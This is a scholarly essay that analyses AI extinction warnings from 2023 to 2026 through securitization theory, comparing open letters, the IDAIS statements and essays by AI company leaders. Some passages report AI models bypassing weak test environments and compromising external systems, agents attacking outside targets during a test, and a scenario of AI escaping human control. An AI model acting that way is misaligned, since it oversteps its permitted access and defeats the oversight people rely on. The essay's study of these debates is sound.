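# AI scientists and company leaders as securitizing actors for extinction risk

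## Securitization theory and the AI extinction warnings

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, the central members of the Copenhagen School, developed the concept in the field of international relations from the late 1980s onward. Researchers have since applied it to war, migration, environmental damage and pandemics.

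Since 2023, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have provided a new case of securitization by warning publicly that the technology they build could kill everyone. According to an essay in Noema, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's top experts signed it. In September 2026, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

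Warnings that AI could cause human extinction fit awkwardly with the usual picture of a security threat. A defence minister who warns of invasion holds public office, names a foreign enemy and answers to a parliament that can grant or refuse the means of defence. Most of the people who warn about AI hold no public office, and some of them run the companies that build the systems. They say the whole human species is at risk, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that no global political authority can act on its behalf. It is therefore unclear who is entitled to declare this threat and who would have to agree for the declaration to have any effect.

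### Security as a speech act

The Copenhagen School's main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. The book starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do some things simply by speaking, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". Its examples of these speech acts, quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, are betting, giving a promise and naming a ship.

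Wæver argued that the word "security" works in the same way. An official who calls a development a security matter is claiming a special right to use whatever means will block it. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, lists three marks of this kind of speech: survival (something of great value will perish), priority of action (the matter has to come before others) and urgency (time is short). The speaker seeks endorsement of emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase from the 1998 book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

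### Who plays which part

The British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates all the roles. Prime Minister Tony Blair was the **securitizing actor**, the person who makes the claim. He presented Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a grave danger to Britain and its allies. Those countries were the **referent object**, which is what the actor says is in danger and has a claim to survive. The **audience** is the people who must accept the claim, and Blair had at least two. According to Paul Roe's study, summarised in the review *'Securitization' revisited*, he won Parliament's formal agreement but not the public's moral support. The armed forces and arms makers were **functional actors**, who strongly affect an issue without declaring the threat or being the thing in danger.

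The functional actor is the least settled of these roles. *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* reports a 2018 email exchange in which Buzan admitted that he and his co-writers had pulled the term "out of the air". Their standard example from environmental politics is a polluting company. The article objects that a polluter is a source of the threat, so "functional actor" understates its role. Arms makers raise a different problem because they often press governments to declare a threat, sometimes to sell weapons and sometimes because they see a real danger.

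A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can resemble both the polluter and the arms maker. Under the 1998 definition, its chief executive stops being a functional actor once he declares the threat himself, even though his company still produces what he warns about. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not have such a speaker in mind when they wrote the definition.

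The audience is a bigger problem for the theory. According to the 1998 book, an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", but the book contains almost nothing else about the audience. Balzacq (2018), in *Théories de la sécuritisation, 1989-2018*, traces this gap to the order in which Wæver developed his ideas. Wæver's early papers focused on the speaker and treated a security claim like a promise, which succeeds if the speaker follows the conventions for making one. He added the audience later, when he wanted securitization to be something people argue over, which a sovereign could not simply decide, but he did not rebuild the theory around it. Stritzel found both versions on a single page of the 1998 book, which describes securitization as a process of building a shared understanding and also as something the utterance alone accomplishes.

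Under the version of the theory in which the utterance is enough, the signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk securitized AI on the day it was published, but under the version in which an audience must also accept the claim, they had only attempted to. Many later scholars take the second view and treat audiences as active parties who decide the outcome.

Securitization theorists disagree about who belongs to the audience. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations, and a speaker can succeed in one and fail in another. In September 2026, for example, AI researchers backed the departing Anthropic employee's warning and the Pentagon rejected it (Constantin 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* defines the audience much more narrowly. It treats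 a securitizing claim as a warning to whoever causes the danger and a promise of protection to whoever faces it, so the claim addresses only those two groups, and anyone else who objects is a functional actor speaking for others. When the threat is to all of humanity (theorists call securitization on that scale macrosecuritization), even this definition includes every living person, because everyone is in danger. AI developers belong to the audience both because they face the danger and because they cause it.

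### The move, its acceptance and the measure

A **securitizing move** is a public claim that something threatens survival and needs urgent, exceptional action, whether or not anyone accepts it. Acceptance is a separate step that depends on other people. An **extraordinary measure** is a further step, an action that breaks otherwise binding rules or procedures, with the threat as its justification. In the Iraq case, Blair's claims were the move, Parliament's vote was the acceptance, and the invasion was the measure.

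On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a speech on the US Senate floor, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported. The speech was a securitizing move rather than an emergency measure, because a senator's speech cannot create a legal emergency. The referent object was humanity, and the audience Sanders wanted to persuade was Congress. Sanders had also been part of the audience for earlier warnings by leading AI researchers, which he had evidently accepted and on which he based his case.

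Audience acceptance is hard to observe. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set a low bar for it. The claim must resonate enough that someone could legitimize emergency measures, so an issue can be securitized before anyone takes such a measure. *'Securitization' revisited* finds this test vague because it doesn't specify how to measure resonance. One proposed remedy is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and a government may change one for reasons unrelated to the alleged threat.

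Not every new rule about a danger counts as extraordinary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class President Biden's 2023 executive order, which obliged developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report their training processes and evaluation results, as normal politics because drug makers and the aviation industry have similar duties. They think securitization would probably have to come first if a government were to register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability. Some theorists, including Balzacq, reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and look for a new policy tailored to the threat, whether or not it breaks any rule. The choice between these standards affects how much of the response to the AI warnings counts as securitization.

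### What helps a move succeed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde give three facilitating conditions, features that make acceptance more likely without guaranteeing it:

1. The claim follows the grammar of security. The speaker describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out.
2. The speaker has authority in the eyes of the audience. This need not be official authority. Juha Vuori, a later theorist, argues that people outside government can use security language to push an issue onto the agenda of decision-makers if they have enough social capital.
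3. The alleged threat has features that help the claim or hinder it. A speaker who can point to something people already fear, such as tanks or polluted water, has an easier task.

Scientists clearly have some of the authority described in the second condition, and they can add to it by technification, which means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can judge. Stritzel sees a deeper disagreement about where authority comes from. In Wæver's more philosophical writings, a successful speech act can create the speaker's authority, with no need for a prior position. Stritzel holds that speakers draw their power from the setting they are already in, so on his view a researcher's record and employer matter before he speaks.

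The third condition is awkward for AI because nobody can point to a previous extinction by machine, so speakers have turned to comparisons and, more recently, to incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes cases in which AI models bypassed weak test environments and compromised external systems. About 400 scientists then called for independent oversight and for initially isolating frontier models from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign and sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Audiences without technical training have to choose between experts who may disagree about whether an incident is an early sign of catastrophe or the result of sloppy work.

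### What the theory leaves undecided

Securitization theorists do not try to establish whether a threat is real. The reason goes back to Austin, who distinguished statements of fact, which are true or false, from utterances such as promises and bets, which succeed or fail. Wæver treated security claims as the second kind of utterance and asked what follows from making them. *Conceptualizing Security*, published by E-International Relations, quotes his description of "securityness" as a quality "not of threats but of their handling".

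False claims can therefore succeed, and true ones can fail. George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, and *'Securitization' revisited* lists this first among its evidence that security issues need not match the facts. Calling an AI warning a securitizing move describes its form and is not evidence for or against the warning.

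Balzacq notes that members of the Copenhagen School generally prefer desecuritization, the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining. Stefan Elbe partly disagrees, arguing from his work on HIV/AIDS that securitizing a disease can be better when it brings the attention and money needed for a quick response.

Securitization theorists and AI researchers both use the word "existential", but they mean different things by it. In securitization theory, an existential threat is relative to the referent object. A speaker can present a state's loss of independence or a firm's bankruptcy as existential, even if nobody would die. In the AI debate, an existential risk is a possible outcome for humanity as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the usual definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002, as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent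 life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The chapter criticizes this definition as too narrow because it excludes mass suffering that stops short of extinction. Extinction risk is a narrower term still, for the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans.

Press reports often blur these meanings. Deccan Chronicle's headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), about a warning by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic, does not specify whether the 50% refers to everyone dying or to something less. Such an estimate also differs from a threat in the theory's sense, but it becomes part of a securitizing move when the speaker combines it with a demand for urgent and exceptional action.

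In one feared scenario, developers build systems more capable than people, the systems escape control, and humanity loses the power to stop them. An expert who answered a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center thought this could happen quickly, through a "rogue AI", or gradually, as people lose their power over the world. The expert judged such an outcome more likely than not unless developers change course. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from smaller disruptions that accumulate until they cross a point of no recovery. Another fear is that people will use AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. SecurityWeek's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* noted in September 2026 that argument over how plausible such scenarios are had grown more heated after several executives endorsed slowing development.

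### The main warnings, March 2023 to December 2026

Some of these texts describe extinction as possible, and others, such as the scientists' letter of October 2026, are mainly calls for containment and oversight. The date of the two essays, 30 November 2026, comes from *We Did Warn You* (therandomarchivist, 2026), a satirical post that cites them by title.

- March 2023: Future of Life Institute, open letter for a six-month pause
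- 30 May 2023: Center for AI Safety, one-sentence statement
- October 2023: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Oxford statement
- March 2024: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing statement
- September 2024: International Dialogues on AI Safety, Venice statement
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*
- By 10 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic
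- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), *We Must Pace the Frontier*
- 13 October 2026: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 scientists in all, open letter
- By 28 November 2026: Nikola Jurkovic, *A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones*
- 30 November 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI), *People Must Remain in Control of the Future*
- 30 November 2026: Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*
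- 2 December 2026: Bernie Sanders, Senate floor speech

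## When an extinction warning counts as a securitizing move

Some of the warnings on this list are not securitizing moves. A securitizing move combines a claim about survival, urgency, and a call for exceptional action. A prediction that AI may kill everyone does not meet this definition on its own, and neither does a policy proposal that AI companies have outside auditors.

The call for action is the main difficulty in deciding whether an extinction warning counts as a securitizing move. A minister who declares a threat usually wants a particular power, so the demand is clear. The organizers of an open letter want many signatures, so they have a reason to keep the demand vague, since it is the part potential signatories are most likely to dispute. Readers then have to judge whether an alarming comparison can take the place of an explicit demand.

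### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and in the rest of it the signatories place that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Each phrase bears on the test:

- "Mitigating" means making a danger smaller. People speak of mitigating floods or recessions, but a general would hardly speak of mitigating an invasion.
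- "The risk of extinction from AI" is about as strong as a claim about survival can get, although the signatories give no probability, date or mechanism.
- "A global priority" puts the issue ahead of most others, but only as one priority among several. "Global" leaves open who should act.
- The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the only part that could count as a call for exceptional action.

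Stritzel lists priority and urgency as separate marks of a security claim. The signatories assert only priority, as nothing in their sentence refers to time.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless see the statement as a complete securitizing move. In their view, the signatories name an existential threat, call for urgent action and go beyond ordinary risk management by comparing AI with nuclear war, a danger that governments have met with exceptional measures. The word "priority" supports their reading. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that money and attention are finite, so a focus on extinction takes both away from present harms such as biased systems and lost jobs. He thought the signatories' choice of "priority" seemed to acknowledge this. Calo was criticizing the statement, but his objection works only if the signatories were claiming that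 extinction risk should take precedence over other problems.

The comparison with pandemics also supports the case against counting the warning as a securitizing move. Governments have closed borders during pandemics, but they fund vaccine research and disease surveillance every year without suspending any rules, so the comparison fits routine budgets as well as emergency powers. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, a professor of AI also complained that the signatories had left "a generic sense of alarm", with no scenario for extinction and no possible action. Calo guessed that mitigation would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science labs, none of which requires breaking a rule.

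The Center for AI Safety, which organized the warning, said it wanted to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found difficult to raise, and to make it widely known that many experts took those risks seriously. An emergency declaration, by contrast, is usually meant to end discussion so that someone can act.

By the strict test, the statement is an incomplete move. It warns of human extinction and calls for the issue to be a priority, but it sets no deadline and proposes no measures. Vuori's looser account suits it better, since the signatories used security language to put an issue on the agenda and could leave the choice of measures to whoever took it up.

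### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, came two months before the one-sentence statement and is far more specific. The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories ask every AI lab to immediately pause training of any system stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They say governments should impose a moratorium if the labs cannot agree on this quickly. They quote OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point" and reply, "That point is now." More than 27,000 people had signed by early May.

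The letter is therefore urgent and proposes a measure, but its survival claim is weaker. The word "extinction" does not appear, and the gravest passages are questions, such as whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Other questions concern propaganda and automated jobs. A question commits its writer to less than an assertion does, and a signatory who worried mainly about propaganda could sign without believing that anyone's survival was at stake.

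The writers also tried to show that a pause would have precedents. A footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies that society has already halted. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff add the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists and government experts prohibited certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They stress that the pause would not apply to systems already on the market and would affect only a very small pool of developers.

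Much of the letter is an ordinary legislative programme of new regulators, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signatories also object to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions and want more people involved, whereas people who declare an emergency generally want fewer. Still, an order to stop work that was lawful the day before is exceptional for the company that receives it. The letter meets the second and third parts of the test, and meets the first only if readers treat its questions as claims. The Freethink critic complained about both texts, but his point about having no action to take applies much more to the May statement than to the letter.

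### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Bengio, Russell and two Tsinghua University computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The signatories of its statement write that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They recommend compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, government monitoring of large data centres and independent audits. Under their proposals, operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crosses agreed red lines, along with every copy, and developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budget on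 safety.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024, makes a similar claim, with a time frame of "within our lifetimes." Its signatories recall that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe, and they use the comparison to ask states to coordinate again. The one-sentence statement contains no such definite request.

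IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, written in Venice in September 2024, warns that the danger "could arrive at any time". The signatories propose "Emergency Preparedness Agreements", but the word "emergency" is misleading because the agreements would not suspend any rules. They would create rules beforehand for registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance. The signatories also want developers to present a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, and note that engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this. Their only drastic proposal is a long-term one, an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

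A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, again called for red lines, along with research on systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The fifth, in London in 2026, shifted the emphasis. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expect people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year, and think societies are unprepared. They place biological misuse close behind, and loss of control over AI last, as one of the broader challenges ahead. The warning has become more urgent and more concrete, but it mainly concerns critical infrastructure and national security rather than human extinction.

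Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the first three statements and concluded that their signatories avoid extraordinary measures. This is hard to reconcile with their own view that compulsory registration and control of powerful AI systems would probably require securitization first, because the Oxford signatories recommend most of such a scheme. The Oxford statement uses the calm language of regulators, but its content has the better claim to be a securitizing move because its proposals go further than anything in the May 2023 sentence.

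### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In the institute's published text, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories and presented the statement as building on earlier letters, including the center's own.

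The May 2023 sentence was weak as a securitizing move because it proposed no measure. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, but its single sentence leaves out the threat. Extinction appears only in the accompanying paragraph, at the end of a list of concerns that include economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and national security. Someone who fears only unemployment could sign in good faith, which probably explains some of the breadth of a coalition that included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

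A legislature could pass the ban through its normal procedure, as many have done with human cloning. No rules would be broken or suspended, so on the strict reading of the theory this would not be securitization. For Balzacq and others, a new policy tailored to the threat would be enough. Unusually for a security measure, the public would have a say in when the ban ends. There is also little urgency in the statement. The only time frame is in the accompanying paragraph, where the signatories note that leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade.

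Read strictly, none of these texts passes all three parts of the test unless the reader infers something it leaves unstated, though the pause letter comes closest.

### Threat grammar and risk grammar

One difficulty is that people can speak of danger in two ways. Olaf Corry (2012), writing about climate politics, separated the language of threats from "riskification". Someone using **threat grammar** describes a direct harm and wants to fend it off. Someone using **risk grammar** describes conditions that could lead to harm and wants to manage them. Corry called this second-order security. He distinguished both from ordinary politics, and Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) used the same three categories to study how countries adapt to climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adopted their scheme, which is roughly as follows.

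| | Threat grammar | Risk grammar | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to something that must survive | Conditions that could harm something people can govern | Something people can measure and adjust |
| What they want | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Giving up some of one good for another |

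Rhinard and colleagues treat the first two columns as two kinds of securitization. Under the 1998 definition, only the first qualifies, because a speaker who wants wider safety margins is not asking anyone to break a rule. Many more of the AI warnings are therefore securitizing moves under the broader view, especially the IDAIS statements.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk grammar, mainly because it makes international agreement easier, but they see drawbacks in both risk and threat grammar. Threat grammar lets governments bypass normal decision-making and draws resources away from other needs. Risk grammar can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves, an effect researchers have described in counterterrorism.

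Extinction warnings fit poorly into both threat grammar and risk grammar. Threat grammar normally involves an enemy, and the people who warn about AI have not settled on one. The danger may be the systems themselves, the companies racing to build them, or a terrorist with access to a chatbot. Risk grammar assumes that the thing at risk can become more resilient, but people can only make extinction less likely, not make a species resilient to it.

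Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic, "more than 10% within a decade", shows why it is hard to decide whether an extinction warning counts as a securitizing move. Read as a statement of risk, it is an estimate like those that engineers make for dams and reactors. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. A regulator could multiply 10% by eight billion people to get 800 million expected deaths, then use that figure in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify very expensive rules, so treating extinction as a risk does not have to mean modest measures.

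Other people will hear the same sentence as describing a threat. They may refuse to weigh extinction against economic growth, however improbable extinction is, because nobody would be left to recover from it. The ten-year limit supports their reading because it adds the urgency that the May 2023 sentence lacks. The request that comes with the number, rather than the number itself, shows which grammar the speaker is using, so an estimate made without a request is not a securitizing move.

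### Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study of 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the two grammars in 25 speech acts, by which they mean documents, statements and articles. The texts came from US government bodies, from technical and scientific organizations and experts they regarded as US-based, and from the press, chiefly CNN and The New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. The most common codes were "security", with 1,367 occurrences, and "risk", with 1,135. "Threat" occurred 383 times and "adversary" 255.

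The contrast between risk grammar and threat grammar is clearest in two government documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read President Biden's October 2023 executive order as risk grammar and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, as threat grammar. In the order, "risk" made up 42.24% of all codings, "regulation" 20.32% and "militarization" 1.60%. In the interim report, "militarization" made up 10.67% and "regulation" 3.34%, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 43.7% in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found neither grammar in two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement in which they identified no adversary and nothing in need of protection.

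They explain the difference mainly by each body's work, since defence institutions look for adversaries and regulatory departments look for hazards to manage. They also consider the party in power, because most threat texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most risk texts from Biden's, but they call that evidence inconclusive.

Humanity was the referent object in most of the scientific and technical texts, including the IDAIS statements, which used risk grammar, and the May 2023 sentence, which used threat grammar. In one exception, a long 2024 essay, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about protecting the "free world", led by the United States, against rivals such as China. Even writers who rejected talk of extinction tended to describe AI's lesser dangers as dangers to humanity. The code "catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times but never with "militarization",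 so talk of catastrophe and talk of military rivalry hardly overlapped.

The gap between the executive order and the commission's report is about sixfold on both measures, too large for small coding errors to explain, but its cause is less certain. An executive order directs agencies, so it would be full of regulatory vocabulary whatever its writers feared. ChatGPT also came out between the two documents. Comparing two texts cannot separate these causes from the one that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer.

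The finding about scientists is weaker because it depends largely on the choice of texts. The few scientific statements in the corpus include the May 2023 sentence and the first three IDAIS statements, all four of which were organized to warn about dangers to everyone. These four are not independent of one another, since at least six of the Oxford signatories, including Bengio and Russell, had already signed the May sentence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also attribute the IDAIS statements to the Center for AI Safety and count them as the work of US-based organizations. American groups helped run the Oxford meeting, but two of its four conveners work in Beijing and a third in Montreal. The evidence shows how one international network of worried scientists speaks, and a sample of all American AI researchers might look quite different.

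Counting codes is also of limited use for the May 2023 sentence, the text that matters most here. The sentence uses "risk" or "risks" twice and never uses "threat", so a word count would put it in risk grammar. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put it in threat grammar, the category that justifies exceptional measures, because of what they take extinction and nuclear war to imply. That interpretation is defensible, but the percentages are not evidence for it. Length may also have influenced the percentages. The IDAIS signatories had room to set out procedures, which look like governance, while the May signatories had only 22 words and no room for any measures.

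The article includes no check of whether a second coder would have made the same choices. Both researchers worked for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study and has an interest in how governments treat such risks. This connection matters more for their policy advice than for their counts.

A second study, Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), used a more mechanical method to map which terms occur near each other in official policy texts of the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. Their program scored pairs of terms within a moving window of 15 words on a scale from −1 to 1, with positive scores for pairs that occur together more often than chance predicts. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.383), though "safety"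 occurs only 26 times in the American texts. In the Chinese texts the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use one name for different things. The EU regulates a product that needs certification, the United States a system that must perform reliably, and China a service that must not disturb social order. The method cannot identify a securitizing move, because it records which words occur together and ignores what anyone claims or demands. But it does not require a reader to decide what each sentence implies before counting it, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had to. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" is among the terms that Guo and Zhang list for any of the three governments.

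## Whose survival is at stake: humanity or the nation

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone makes humanity the referent object. The danger is then the technology itself, and every developer adds to it. Officials who treat AI as a security matter usually make a country the referent object instead. The danger is then that a rival will get the technology first, and the country's own developers become part of its defence.

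### Why humanity is a weak referent object

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritization" in 2009. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarize it as a claim about one global danger that organizes many smaller security claims around it. The Cold War was the model case. Western governments presented Soviet communism as a threat to a whole way of life, so a civil war in Greece and a spy trial in London counted as parts of the same struggle. Soviet leaders described capitalism in similar terms.

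Each side claimed to defend mankind, but each also needed the other as an enemy. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde observed in their 1998 book that middle-sized groups, above all states and nations, last best as referent objects because rivalry with similar groups strengthens their members' sense of belonging together. Humanity has no similar group to compete with, so speakers who warn of human extinction lack such an enemy. An AI system that escaped control might become one. Amodei (2026) came close to describing this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he wrote that the OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets during a test in July had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". But an American company had built those agents, so frightened people elsewhere could blame the United States instead.

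Humanity also has no government. A state whose leaders accept a threat claim can pass laws, raise taxes and send troops. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto them. A scientist who convinced people all over the world would still have to persuade separate governments, each answerable to one nation.

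Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that nobody has yet macrosecuritized nuclear weapons or climate change, despite many attempts. They studied the 1940s talks on international control of atomic energy and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They argue that a speaker who says humanity's time may run out challenges the system of sovereign states. Policymakers work inside that system, and it inclines them to decide that humanity can live with the danger indefinitely, which they call "eternalizing" the threat. Their conclusion depends on a demanding standard of success, since governments did sign treaties on both subjects, though they kept their arsenals and set their own emissions targets.

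Some scholars doubt that successful securitization on humanity's behalf would be welcome. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Whoever was accepted as humanity's protector could claim authority over everybody, and no outside body could reject that claim.

### Nathan Sears on why great powers fail to act

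Hobson and Corry were replying to Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations whose doctoral dissertation was about the failure of macrosecuritization. In its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. He argued that the great powers decide the matter between them because no world body can speak for humanity, and that their leaders face two competing stories. In "humanity securitization", the common danger comes first. In "national securitization", each power fears the others more than it fears the common danger, so it builds up its own strength.

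Sears thought three things influence whether leaders put humanity's survival or the nation's first: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much power domestic securitizing actors have over officials and what interests they pursue, and what leaders believe about threats. It follows that a securitizing move on behalf of humanity has its best chance when no state is quickly gaining or losing power, when influential domestic actors speak for humanity, and when leaders fear the danger more than they fear each other.

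He studied three cases, beginning with atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work and offered to give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The United States had a monopoly that the Soviet Union was hurrying to end, a highly unstable distribution of power, and the talks failed.

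The Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated between 1968 and 1972, was more successful. President Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal in 1969, and the treaty banned a whole class of weapons. But both superpowers already had large nuclear forces, so biological weapons were of limited military use to them. The treaty also included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The case suggests that rivals will accept a shared rule when they give up little by doing so. This is discouraging for AI, which both the American and Chinese governments expect to be extremely valuable.

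The third case was AI from 2014 onward. Sears died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, the day after presenting a paper on why states fail to securitize threats to humanity and six days before the pause letter's date. His work on AI therefore predates all the main warnings. Three cases are also very few for testing three conditions, especially when a researcher can judge each condition after learning the outcome.

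In another paper, Sears assessed whether eight leading states could destroy humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States could. The lack of a world government is therefore a little less discouraging, because an agreement among two or three states would cover most of the danger.

### Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken for both referents, humanity and the nation. In May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction and asked senators to require licences for the most powerful models. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing that its chairman, Ted Cruz, had titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman now stressed competition with China, saying the American lead was not large. He argued for more data centres and energy, and thought it would be "disastrous"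 to require government approval before a company released a model.

He warned about losing a lead, which is much less serious than a nation's destruction, and he wanted fewer rules rather than emergency ones, so the testimony was not a full securitizing move on the nation's behalf. Still, he now described a kind of control that he had recommended in 2023 to protect everyone as a danger to the country. He may have changed his mind, adapted to a committee that disliked regulation, or followed his company's interests, and the testimony does not show which.

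Leopold Aschenbrenner made a complete securitizing move in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, with a referent object, a deadline, an enemy and an exceptional measure. He predicted that AI could take over the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that vastly superhuman systems would follow soon after. He argued that whoever had these systems first would gain a decisive military advantage, so the free world had to get them before China. He wrote that "the core AGI infrastructure must be controlled by America" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He expected the US government to take over the effort in something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

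Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously. He argued that a country would need a comfortable lead to be able to spend months making its systems safe, so he saw the nation's victory as the way to protect humanity.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines the same concerns but puts more weight on slowing down. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He rejects a pause, however, because of AI's benefits, because he believes companies can build it safely, and because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

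The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would help show whether concern for humanity or for the nation drives his position. If he said yes, fear of China would be his only real obstacle, and a reliable treaty would remove it. The blogger suspects he would say no, which would mean that he would not support a pause even if states cooperated perfectly.

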